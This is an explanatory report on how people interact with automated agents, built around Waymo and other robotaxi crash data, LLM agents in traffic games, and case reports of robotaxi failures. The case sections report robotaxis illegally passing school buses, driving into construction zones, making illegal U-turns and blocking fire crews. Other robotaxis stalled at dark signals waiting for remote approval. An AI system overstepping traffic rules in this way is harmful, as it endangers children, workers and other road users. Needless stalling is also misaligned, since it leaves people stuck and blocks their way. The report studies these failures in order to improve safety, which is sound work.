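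The five models tested were all small and fast, and they failed in different ways. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick had a higher collision risk than people without being more likely to cross first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was more likely to cross first but also took more risk. GPT-5.4 mini was safer than people but gave way too often. Frequent braking was not enough to make a model safe. Llama chose to slow down at 39% of the recorded moments, compared with a third for people, but still had a higher collision risk.

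Instructing the models to predict the other player's next move before acting made little difference. Instructing them to put avoiding a collision ahead of crossing reduced the risk, but it also made them less likely than people to cross first, a usual drawback of defensive policies.

Yang and colleagues then compared the good human games with the bad ones and found three regularities, which they wrote into the prompts as norms:

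- **The outcome becomes clear early.** They measured uncertainty as −Σ p·log₂ p, where the p's are the estimated chances that the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first or the two collide. This is 1.58 if all three are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. If the total built up over the game passed 5.27, the model had to do something decisive.
- **One player pushes and the other yields.** They turned each player's progress and speed into an angle, from 0° for selfish play to 90° for generous play. In good games the two angles add up to about 90°.
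- **The player with the advantage goes first.** The advantage can come from being closer or faster. The vehicle also has one because a collision costs it less.

With these norms, the predicted collision risk of DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama fell below that of people, and they were as likely as people to cross first.

For live play, the researchers trained small neural networks to copy DeepSeek's choices under each prompt, and 24 new participants played against them. With the norms prompt, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the basic prompt and 43% higher than in games between people. The human players also earned more against the network trained on the norms prompt than against any other, averaging 68 points.

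The cautious version did much better here than its results on the recordings suggested. The norms' combined score was only 12% higher, so the cautious version outscored pairs of people by about 28%. This is probably because live opponents, unlike recorded ones, could use the turn it gave them. The human benchmark may also have been rather low, because the researchers paid people by rank, which gave them a reason to compete.

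Participants didn't know that all their opponents were software, so the experiment can't show whether they would have exploited a machine they recognised. Norms taken from people's behaviour can also include habits that a designer should not copy. Under the norm about advantage, for example, pedestrians would give way because they would be hurt more, while traffic law often gives them priority for the same reason.

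### Sharing something scarce

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) lists financial trading, cybersecurity and shared computing alongside driving as areas where people and AI systems interact strategically. Like a road, a server slows down when too many users arrive at once.

Leaving some slack is useful outside traffic too. A car with a long gap ahead can let the gap shrink instead of braking. A program that waits a random time before retrying a failed request, and tends to wait longer after each failure, helps an overloaded server recover.

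The results about steadying a line of cars carry over less well. A driver responds mainly to the car ahead, so one steady car can smooth the traffic behind it. On a server, every user affects all the others at once, and an agent that holds back may just leave more capacity for agents that don't. The 12 warned agents helped on the two roads by choosing differently from the rest, not by being gentler.

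People may also resist a change that makes the system more efficient. Waldner and colleagues point out that users judge an allocation against their current share and strongly dislike losing part of what they have.

### What people can see

Pedestrians manage without gestures because they can see a car slowing down. A software agent gives few such early cues. The people it affects may see only a finished action, such as a deleted file or a cancelled booking, and may not know that an agent was involved.

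People can still adapt to an agent they can't see, as the players on the two roads did. But those players repeated the same choice 39 times and learned the result within seconds. Someone who deals with a company's agent twice a year doesn't get that kind of practice.

A designer can add a cue by making the agent announce its plan and wait before acting. But users who have learned to trust the announcements could stop checking what the agent does, as could happen with the signal lights on cars.

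One advantage of software over traffic is that the operator can record every action an agent takes. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than that record. Ezaki and colleagues found that 89% of the reasons agents gave in one of the warned runs mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, but they caution that such statements don't show how the model reached its choice.

### Rules and defensive policies

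Everyone on a given road is subject to the same traffic law, but software agents share little beyond technical formats. Two agents from different companies may have no agreed way to decide which goes first.

A rule for agents, like the rule at a four-way stop, has to work when everybody's position is the same. Yang and colleagues had each network play against a copy of itself, and the versions without the norm about advantage scored lower because two identical players had no basis for deciding who should yield. Such ties are easier to break in software than on a road, because a program can take a numbered place in a queue or lock a file so that nobody else can edit it at the same time.

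Defensive policies are harder to transfer. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for keeping a safe distance, can guarantee safety because tyres and brakes limit what the car ahead can do in the next second. Nothing comparable limits what another program might send to an agent. Designers can instead limit their own agent, for example by denying it permission to delete anything. Unlike RSS, this protection holds however badly others behave.

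Caution has drawbacks for software agents, as it does in traffic. An agent that asks for approval at every step is much like a robot frozen in a crowd, and its user may respond by approving everything without reading it. Software agents can avoid some of these drawbacks because many of their actions are reversible. For example, an agent working on a copy of a database can be less cautious than a car.

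### Speed of reaction

In a line of cars, a half-second delay in reacting can turn a small disturbance into hard braking. The agents choosing between two roads without a broadcast had a similar problem. Nearly all of them responded fully to the previous day's traffic, so they overshot every day. Both problems come from reacting strongly to old information. Making agents react more weakly, or at different times, should help wherever many of them follow the same delayed signal.

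Assumptions from traffic about who is faster don't carry over to language-model agents. An automated car usually reacts sooner than a person, but the language models were too slow for a six-second crossing game. In office work, though, an agent may finish dozens of steps while its supervisor is still reading about the first. A supervisor that far behind can't take back control within a second or two, as a driver sometimes can, so the agent has to be designed to pause. OpenAI, for instance, built its web-browsing agent Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences.

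### Identical copies

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. Each new robotaxi needs a car and can obstruct only nearby vehicles, while copies of an agent cost far less and can all visit the same website in the same minute.

Traffic research gives good reason to worry about agents that behave alike. Seven identical cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) turned a small slowdown into a large one, and simulated cars in Gothenburg got in each other's way when they all tried to change lanes at once. The two-road agents had a similar problem, since each choice seemed reasonable on its own but turned out badly when 47 others made it too.

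Using models from several companies might not help much. Mixing car brands didn't prevent amplification at short gaps in the Hungarian tests. In the two-road game, the warning pushed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same direction. Nobody has yet tested a mixture of them in that game, so their differences might still be enough to break up the crowd.

Random choice would solve the two-road game almost completely, but it would be disastrous for deciding which side of the road to drive on. Designers therefore need to know whether agents in a given situation do better by acting alike or by acting differently. A general-purpose agent will face both kinds of situation and often won't be able to tell which one it is in.

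### Who bears the harm

A crash can injure anyone present, including the passengers of the car that caused it. With software agents, the loss may fall on the person who delegated the task. If the agents in the 15-agent groups had been working for clients, those clients would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as the people who chose for themselves. The group average of 71 minutes doesn't show this difference. Similarly, an overall crash rate can fall while the risk for the remaining human drivers rises.

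Fear of injury limits how far people will exploit a cautious car, since a pedestrian who misjudges it may die. Someone who tricks a shopping agent into paying too much takes no such risk. The economic games that people played with AI partners may therefore be a better guide to how people will treat software agents than the recordings from real roads.

Agents can also harm someone who never dealt with them, such as a patient who can't get an appointment because agents have reserved every slot. That person has no chance to adapt and may never find out why the slots were gone.

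### Who is liable

After a crash, the police can usually identify the vehicles and their owners, and courts have long experience of dividing the blame. With a software agent, the responsible party might be the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent, the business that deployed it or the user who gave the instruction. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues list this spread of accountability as an ethical problem and call for research on responsibility and liability for harms that no single system caused.

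The two-road jam is a small example of such a harm. The group lost 35 minutes per trip compared with an even split. Because no agent broke a rule and the warning was a sensible forecast, no one would be liable under a law that requires fault.

As with cars, designing agents to avoid blame doesn't necessarily prevent harm. For example, a company could protect itself by having its agent ask users to confirm every action, which would shift the blame to users without preventing many mistakes.

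Licence plates are worth copying for AI agents. If agents carried an identity that others could check, the person affected would at least know whom to contact. The requirement would be harder to enforce than on a road, where a car without plates is easy to spot.

### Testing groups instead of single agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* criticises developing and testing AI systems in isolation when they will soon interact with each other. It recommends testing how well models cooperate, running open-ended simulations of many agents, and checking how closely the results match real deployments. It also suggests learning from the regulation of financial markets, where automated systems already interact with high stakes. Ezaki and colleagues add that testers should vary the messages agents receive and report the negative effects on each type of participant separately.

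The track experiments support testing at full scale, because tests with two cars understated how unstable a line of seven would be. A test with two or three agents could be misleading in the same way if thousands will eventually run together.

Until such tests are common, developers can limit what a group of agents can do. Anthropic, for example, caps how many agents can run at once in a session of its managed-agent service and how far they can delegate tasks to one another. Such a cap works within one company's service, but it can't prevent a jam among agents from ten companies that all read the same forecast.

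Large tests are far cheaper with software than with cars. Ezaki and colleagues collected 118,000 agent decisions for their main comparison, while most of the track experiments used between 7 and 25 vehicles. Adding people makes the tests harder to run. The mixed groups needed 240 participants, and a server fault and difficulty filling some groups stretched the work over four days. Testing agents alone would have been quicker, but it would have missed both how quickly people adapted and how much longer the agents' trips were than people's.

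## Crash records of driverless cars among human drivers

Nearly every vehicle a driverless car meets today has a human driver, so driverless cars' crash records help show whether encounters between people and machines are riskier than those between two people.

The best independent estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation that car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile.

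### Deciding what counts as a crash

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of their driverless cars. Until June 2025, the rule covered almost any physical contact. Data on human drivers' crashes come mainly from the police, who receive no report of more than half of US crashes. Comparing the two sets of data directly would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

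Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted an incident as reportable if an airbag inflated, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Agreement between two of the three researchers settled a case, and all three discussed the rest.

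The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies, many of them duplicates. They removed the duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, and events that weren't crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Of the remaining 736 incidents, they judged that 80 would have been reported to the police and 79 might have been, and they counted both groups.

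Only Waymo published enough mileage to compare crash rates. Its cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, based on police records from Arizona, California and Texas. Both rates exclude freeways, which driverless Waymos did not use at the time.

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on how incidents are coded. Counting all 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in the final sample would put their rate at 1.8 times the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases would put it 88% below the human rate.

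Some of the reports mention the police, which allows a partial check. Police were mentioned in 16% of the cases that the researchers had coded as not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the definite ones. If those percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of the 372 incidents. Using 83 crashes instead of 64 gives a reduction of 59%. The true reduction could be somewhat smaller than 68%, although police may take more interest in a minor crash when one of the cars has no driver.

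### Differences between cities

| Urban area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
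| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is based on only two crashes, so Waymo's true crash rate there could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

The smaller reduction in San Francisco probably has more to do with the human crash rate used for comparison than with Waymo. Teoh and colleagues calculated that rate for the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Crash rates are usually higher in denser places.

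Waymo publishes its own comparison, which weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, its human injury-crash rates are almost 1.5 times those of Teoh and colleagues, about the difference that correcting for unreported crashes alone would produce. In San Francisco, its human rate is more than five times theirs. Most of that gap probably comes from the weighting by location, which makes the San Francisco benchmark unusually sensitive to the analyst's choice of areas.

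In its latest figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had. Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano said the 95% reduction corresponds to about 3 crashes instead of 58 (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*).

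The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo has now driven 21 million miles, the reduction is 84%, so the earlier result there was probably due to chance.

The fleet is growing so fast that the independent study by Teoh and colleagues is already out of date. An update by Waymo (2026) covered just over 220 million miles to the end of March. The fleet drove about 50 million more in the next three months, as many as the independent study covered in four years. The study's data also end before Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025.

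### Do people hit driverless cars from behind?

A driver who runs into the car ahead usually wasn't looking or misjudged when it would slow down. Inattentive drivers are as likely to hit a car driven by a person as a driverless one. So if people hit driverless cars from behind more often than they hit each other, it is probably because they can't predict when driverless cars will brake.

The early record seemed to show that, since Millard-Ball said almost all the collisions involving Google's cars had happened this way. But this is a share of crashes, and it doesn't show how often the cars crashed. If a car never hit anyone, all its crashes would be other people's mistakes, even if others hit it less often than average. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2017 study, by two of the same researchers, in which the crash rate of Google's cars was already 64% below that of human drivers.

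In the newer study's data on two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones. The second figure comes from only 13 crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The data are therefore evidence against a large increase in such crashes, but they don't establish a decrease.

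Waymo's larger dataset suggests that the decrease in Waymos being hit from behind may be small. It includes 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, compared with the 169 expected from human drivers, but doesn't show how often the Waymo was in front. Every two-vehicle crash of this kind has one car in front and one behind, so human drivers would be in front in about half of the 169, or roughly 85. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, the Waymo was in front in 13 of 15 cases. If the same proportion applied here, the Waymo would have been in front in about 76 of the 88 crashes, which is about 10% fewer than expected. If it was in front in all 88, that would be about 4% more than expected.

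On this evidence, human drivers rear-end Waymos about as often as they rear-end each other, or slightly less often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Waymos brake in ways that following drivers can't anticipate. Waymos may still be somewhat unpredictable but make up for it by driving more slowly or braking more smoothly.

The counts also leave out most minor collisions. Teoh and colleagues judged that 209 of 262 front-to-rear incidents across all companies were too slight for anyone to report. A car that stops for no obvious reason on a slow street would mostly cause slight front-to-rear crashes like these.

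Front-to-rear crashes are now the main type of injury crash involving Waymo's cars. They make up nearly half of the total, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. The reduction was much larger at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would be expected to have 404. Software can stop a car from running a red light, but it has much less control over what the driver behind does.

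### Other operators

There is little comparable data about companies other than Waymo. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that closed in December 2024, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the data that Teoh and colleagues studied. They judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of these, compared with 16% of Waymo's crashes. They couldn't calculate how often Cruise's cars crashed because they didn't have its mileage.

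Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla's safety reports give one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver, but comparing the two is unfair to the robotaxis because their count comes from federal reports, which include contacts that a human driver might never mention. Waymo's 372 incidents, or one every 134,000 miles, are a better comparison. Tesla's robotaxis seem to have crashed about twice as often as Waymo's, though the reporting rules changed between the two counts.

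CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* mentions two crashes with minor injuries. That is 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, slightly below Waymo's estimate of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin. But with only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere between 0.3 and 9.

In July 2026, Tesla said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the human crash rate Waymo estimates across its cities, average drivers would have about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and about a one-in-four chance of having none. Tesla's record is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if "notable incidents" includes every injury crash.

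It is also harder to tell whether software or a person was driving in Tesla's crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* explains that Tesla lets remote operators drive its cars, while remote workers at other companies typically only advise the software. Some of Tesla's crashes happened while a remote operator was driving.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, has published a prediction of its cars' safety rather than a crash record. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that developers largely decide for themselves when their driverless cars are safe enough, because there is no federal performance standard. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports that the company combines the risks from software, hardware and fleet operations into one estimate of miles per collision, injury or death, and checks it against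 a target before each safety-relevant change. This may be a sensible way to decide on a release, but only crash data can show whether the estimate was right.

### What the critics say

The transport writer Zipper (2026) collected the main objections to the claim that robotaxis are safer in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, in the magazine The Argument, replied to many of them.

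**Driverless cars have driven too few miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers.** Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles. The Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman told Zipper that this made Waymo's death rate worse than that of American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. The Argument replies that the two figures measure different things. Waymo's counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, while the human figure divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, and a fatal crash often involves several. By Waymo's measure, human drivers have one fatal crash per 56 million miles, so they would have had 2.3 in 127 million miles.

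Neither calculation can show whether Waymo's cars have fatal crashes more or less often than human drivers. With only two fatal crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths alone.

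Waymo's crashes and injuries are common enough to compare with those of human drivers, and the differences are large. Zipper's further conclusion, that we don't know whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than a trip with a human driver, therefore doesn't follow for Waymo.

**Control over the data.** Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that no unbiased, transparent analysis existed and that researchers lacked the raw data. The Argument points out that anyone can download Waymo's crash list. Teoh and colleagues have since produced an analysis from outside the company, but they relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions that companies write and partly redact. They want regulators to require every operator to report its mileage.

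**Slower roads.** Liu also objected that Waymo drives mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both comparisons leave out freeways for human drivers too, but the remaining streets still differ. In the independent study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can tell how much of the 68% comes from slower streets. Waymo's weighting by location should reduce the problem, and it gives a larger benefit.

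Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers, which lowers the injury count because nobody can be hurt inside an empty car. In the independent study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Six of those crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. If the rate had been the same for empty cars as for occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and the reduction would have been about 66% instead of 75%. Empty cars therefore explain only a small part of the reduction. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

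Electrek argues that robotaxis should have to match good drivers, not an average that includes drunk and exhausted people. Teoh and colleagues agree that whether they do is a legitimate question, but say their own question is too. For the encounter model, the average driver is the right comparison if robotaxis replace ordinary drivers. If they mainly replace taxis, they should be compared with professional drivers, who may be considerably safer.

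A first attempt at that comparison failed. In July 2026, Nessen reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that researchers at Hunter College and the group Open Plans had calculated that Waymo's cars had serious or fatal crashes 1.5 times as often per mile as New York's for-hire vehicles. The Waymo figure was based on three crashes. Miller (2026) noted in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that in one of them, a person driving at 98 mph had hit a line of cars, one of them an empty Waymo, at a red light.

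The researchers later retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's early record "encouraging", but still asks for a comparison with professional drivers before New York licenses robotaxis. That request is reasonable, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data on professional drivers' crashes and mileage.

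Zipper's headline is about robotaxis, but nearly all the evidence is about Waymo. A spokesperson for the Insurance Institute told Zipper that there was too little data on Tesla and Zoox to draw conclusions. The Argument responds that cities decide whether to admit a particular company, so Waymo's record is what matters when Waymo applies. Both points are right, so a good record for Waymo shouldn't help another company get a permit.

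**More driving.** Crashes can increase even if the crash rate per mile falls, if people travel further by car. Zipper calculates that if cars were 20% safer but total driving rose by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%. Robotaxis may also draw passengers from public transport, which Streetsblog NYC (2026) describes as 95% safer than cars.

Waymo replies that, with its safety record, total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased. This isn't the right calculation, because whether crashes increase depends on how many human-driven miles the robotaxis replace. If robotaxis have a crash rate per mile 68% lower than human drivers, crashes increase only if they drive more than 3.1 miles for every human-driven mile they replace. A robotaxi that replaces a human-driven taxi should stay well below that ratio, because the taxi also drives empty between passengers. A robotaxi trip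 that replaces a bus passenger's trip removes hardly any human-driven miles, so it almost certainly adds to crashes.

### What the record implies for the encounter model

In the encounter model, a is the risk of a crash when two human drivers meet, and b is the risk when a human driver meets a driverless car. If Waymos and human drivers meet about the same number of vehicles per mile, and people drive nearly all of those vehicles, then Waymo's crash rate divided by the human drivers' crash rate is b/a.

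The overall result from Teoh and colleagues gives a b/a of about 0.32. Crashes between exactly two vehicles fit the model better and give 0.36 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48). Waymo's injury figures for the three main types of vehicle-to-vehicle crash give 0.18.

All of these ratios are far below 1, so the model predicts no initial rise in risk. With a ratio of 0.36, replacing the first 1% of human-driven vehicles would lower the average risk per encounter by about 1.3%. People who keep driving would also benefit, because a Waymo is less likely to crash with them than the driver it replaces. This is evidence against Sivak and Schoettle's concern that conventional vehicles might become less safe, at least for driverless cars as good as Waymo's.

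In the independent study, the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but this was based on three crashes. Waymo's larger dataset had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

### Risks that the ratio does not capture

A driverless car can cause a crash without touching anything, for example when a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits somebody else. Companies must report crashes to which their car allegedly contributed, but Waymo leaves those in which nothing touched its car out of its comparison with human drivers. Police data don't list untouched vehicles either, so this keeps the comparison fair, but it omits this kind of harm. To outweigh the reduction in two-vehicle crashes, a Waymo would have to provoke about 1.8 more crashes between other vehicles per million miles than a human driver does, or nearly two for every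 two-vehicle crash of its own. It seems unlikely that so many would go unnoticed, but nobody has measured the number.

The record also comes from traffic in which driverless cars are very rare, so it contains almost no information about how they behave with each other. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars in 2023. If encounters between two driverless cars were as dangerous as those between two human drivers, and mixed encounters were 0.36 times as dangerous (b = 0.36), traffic would be safest at 50% automation, the opposite of the peak in risk that Miller expects. Mixed encounters could also become riskier as people learn to exploit these cars, but they would have to become about 2.8 times as risky as in the independent study to match encounters between human drivers.

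A larger gap is that the Waymo record doesn't cover driver assistance. Miller's argument for a dangerous middle period depends heavily on cars that hand control back to a person, so the record can't test it. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in which an airbag inflated from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Much of the increase may reflect more use, and the drivers, roads and cars differ too much from Waymo's for a direct comparison.

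Confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent and that next month's software is as safe as last month's. Koopman told Zipper that a bad update could change a fleet's safety overnight, and suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. The Next Web reports that Zoox recalled its entire fleet three weeks before publishing its safety method.

An update that made every Waymo five times as likely to crash would soon be obvious. The fleet now drives about 17 million miles a month and has roughly 11 injury crashes, so the monthly count would rise to nearly 60. A fault that matters only in rare conditions, such as a citywide power cut, is much harder to detect. The fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles with the fault before it had any effect on the crash rate, and it could then affect every car on the same day.

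## Case reports: when people could not predict or reach the machine

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped. Fortune (2025) described some that switched on their hazard lights and did not cross the intersection. Others stopped in the middle of it, so drivers had to swerve around them. A stopped car that nobody hits doesn't appear in crash statistics, so case reports are the main evidence about such failures.

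### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

Drivers in California have to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's software contains the same rule, and the company's first statement, quoted in a second Fortune article (2025), attributed the trouble to the scale of the outage. Waymo gave a fuller explanation three days later. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), a car at a dark signal occasionally sends a request for someone to confirm the safest choice. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo could not keep up with these requests.

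Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose 500 cars share five remote workers, who each need half a minute per request, so they can answer ten a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a request every two hours, or about four a minute across the fleet. That is less than half of what the workers can handle, so nobody waits long. Now suppose that in a power cut each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. Ten cars a minute get their answer and drive for ten minutes, so only about 100 are moving at any time. The other 400 are standing still, with an average wait of 40 minutes.

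People at the intersection couldn't have known any of this. Hazard lights usually mean a breakdown, and a driver who could see that the way was clear couldn't tell the car. The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stopped in the road and cut off from their remote staff.

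Waymo told the fleet to pull over and park, brought the cars back to its depots in waves, and resumed service on Sunday evening. It then gave the cars' software more context about regional power cuts, which should reduce requests in the next blackout but doesn't help with other events that affect many cars at once. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, points out that being inside one was worse than ordinary gridlock. Ordinary cars were stuck in the same jam, so the robotaxis didn't cause all of the trouble, but a car with no power and no driver is harder to move.

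### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, traffic on an undivided road must stop in both directions. Children rely on this, and some cross without looking.

In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta was leaving a driveway that a stopped school bus partly blocked. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side while children were getting off. Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's position. That may well be true, but a human driver in the same position could have guessed what was happening from the bus and the children.

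The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses. Waymo updated its software and in December filed a software recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. The district reported further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry.

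An Austin school police official complained that 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a school bus never get a second ticket, whereas Waymo's system didn't seem to be learning. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does, but it shows how the district saw the problem. Fines corrected human drivers, while correcting Waymo's cars depended on the company's engineers finding the right fix.

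### Fire crews and closed roads

In January 2023, a driverless Cruise car approached the hoses at a fire in San Francisco. Firefighters would have shouted at a human driver to stop. They tried to stop this car and succeeded only after breaking one of its front windows, according to a letter from the city's transport agencies to the state regulator.

A California law passed in 2024 requires companies, from July 2026, to give emergency crews a dedicated phone line and to fit each driverless car with a voice link to a remote operator. When officials send a message that an area is closed, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This is a sensible remedy for a single fire, but in a blackout it would depend on phone networks and remote staff, both of which ran short in December 2025.

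The problem remained just before those requirements took effect. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses, along with close calls involving pedestrians and cyclists.

Construction zones led to the largest intervention of 2026. Road workers use cones and signs to change a road's rules for a few hours, and people working behind a closed ramp don't expect traffic to come down it. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Daniel Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). Less than five months later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*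 (2026) quotes the company linking the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in every city (Weaver, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, 2026).

The November encounters may have had a different cause from the ones in June, but the recall was followed by an order about the same kind of place, which suggests that the first repair was too narrow. Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that software fixes haven't always solved the problem. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's fleet spreading to 15 American cities and continually meeting situations it isn't prepared for.

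The crash comparisons in the previous section exclude freeways, so they are not evidence for or against the regulator's judgement that this was an imminent hazard.

### People who stop the cars on purpose

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. They could predict very well how the car would react. A human driver would have got out and taken the cone off, but the robotaxi had to wait for someone to remove it.

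The activists were protesting against the companies, and an empty car was a convenient target. In other cases, someone was inside the car. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman in the back seat for her phone number. The car wouldn't drive towards them, so she was stuck until they left. She could contact Waymo's support staff, but they couldn't make the men move. A taxi driver might have reversed, sounded the horn or argued with them.

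A crowd set fire to an empty Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Waymo then withdrew its cars from the area. These attacks are not evidence about cautious driving, because people could have burned a more assertive car just as easily. The cone and the two men are better examples of people exploiting a car's caution, since both cases depended on knowing that the car would stay put.

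### Waymo's more assertive driving

Changing Lanes describes a robotaxi in San Francisco's Mission District that sat behind a double-parked delivery van, waiting for certainty that it could pass, when a person would have edged out and gone around. Nobody was hurt, but if a company ran thousands of cars in a crowded city and many of them did this, it would be unworkable for the company and for the people behind them.

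By 2025, Waymo was deliberately changing how its cars drove. It told The Wall Street Journal that it wanted them to be "confidently assertive" and that this had been necessary to expand in San Francisco. The company argues partly that assertive cars are more predictable, because other drivers expect a car to take its turn and are confused when it hangs back. This is reasonable, and the filmed encounters at four-way stops support it. But people who got used to the old behaviour have to learn the new one, with no notice on the street of when it changed.

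Critics worry that the cars are picking up people's bad habits along with their useful ones. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo after seeing it make an illegal U-turn. There was no driver to ticket, so they contacted the company. Since July 2026, the 2024 California law has also allowed police to issue the company a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law.

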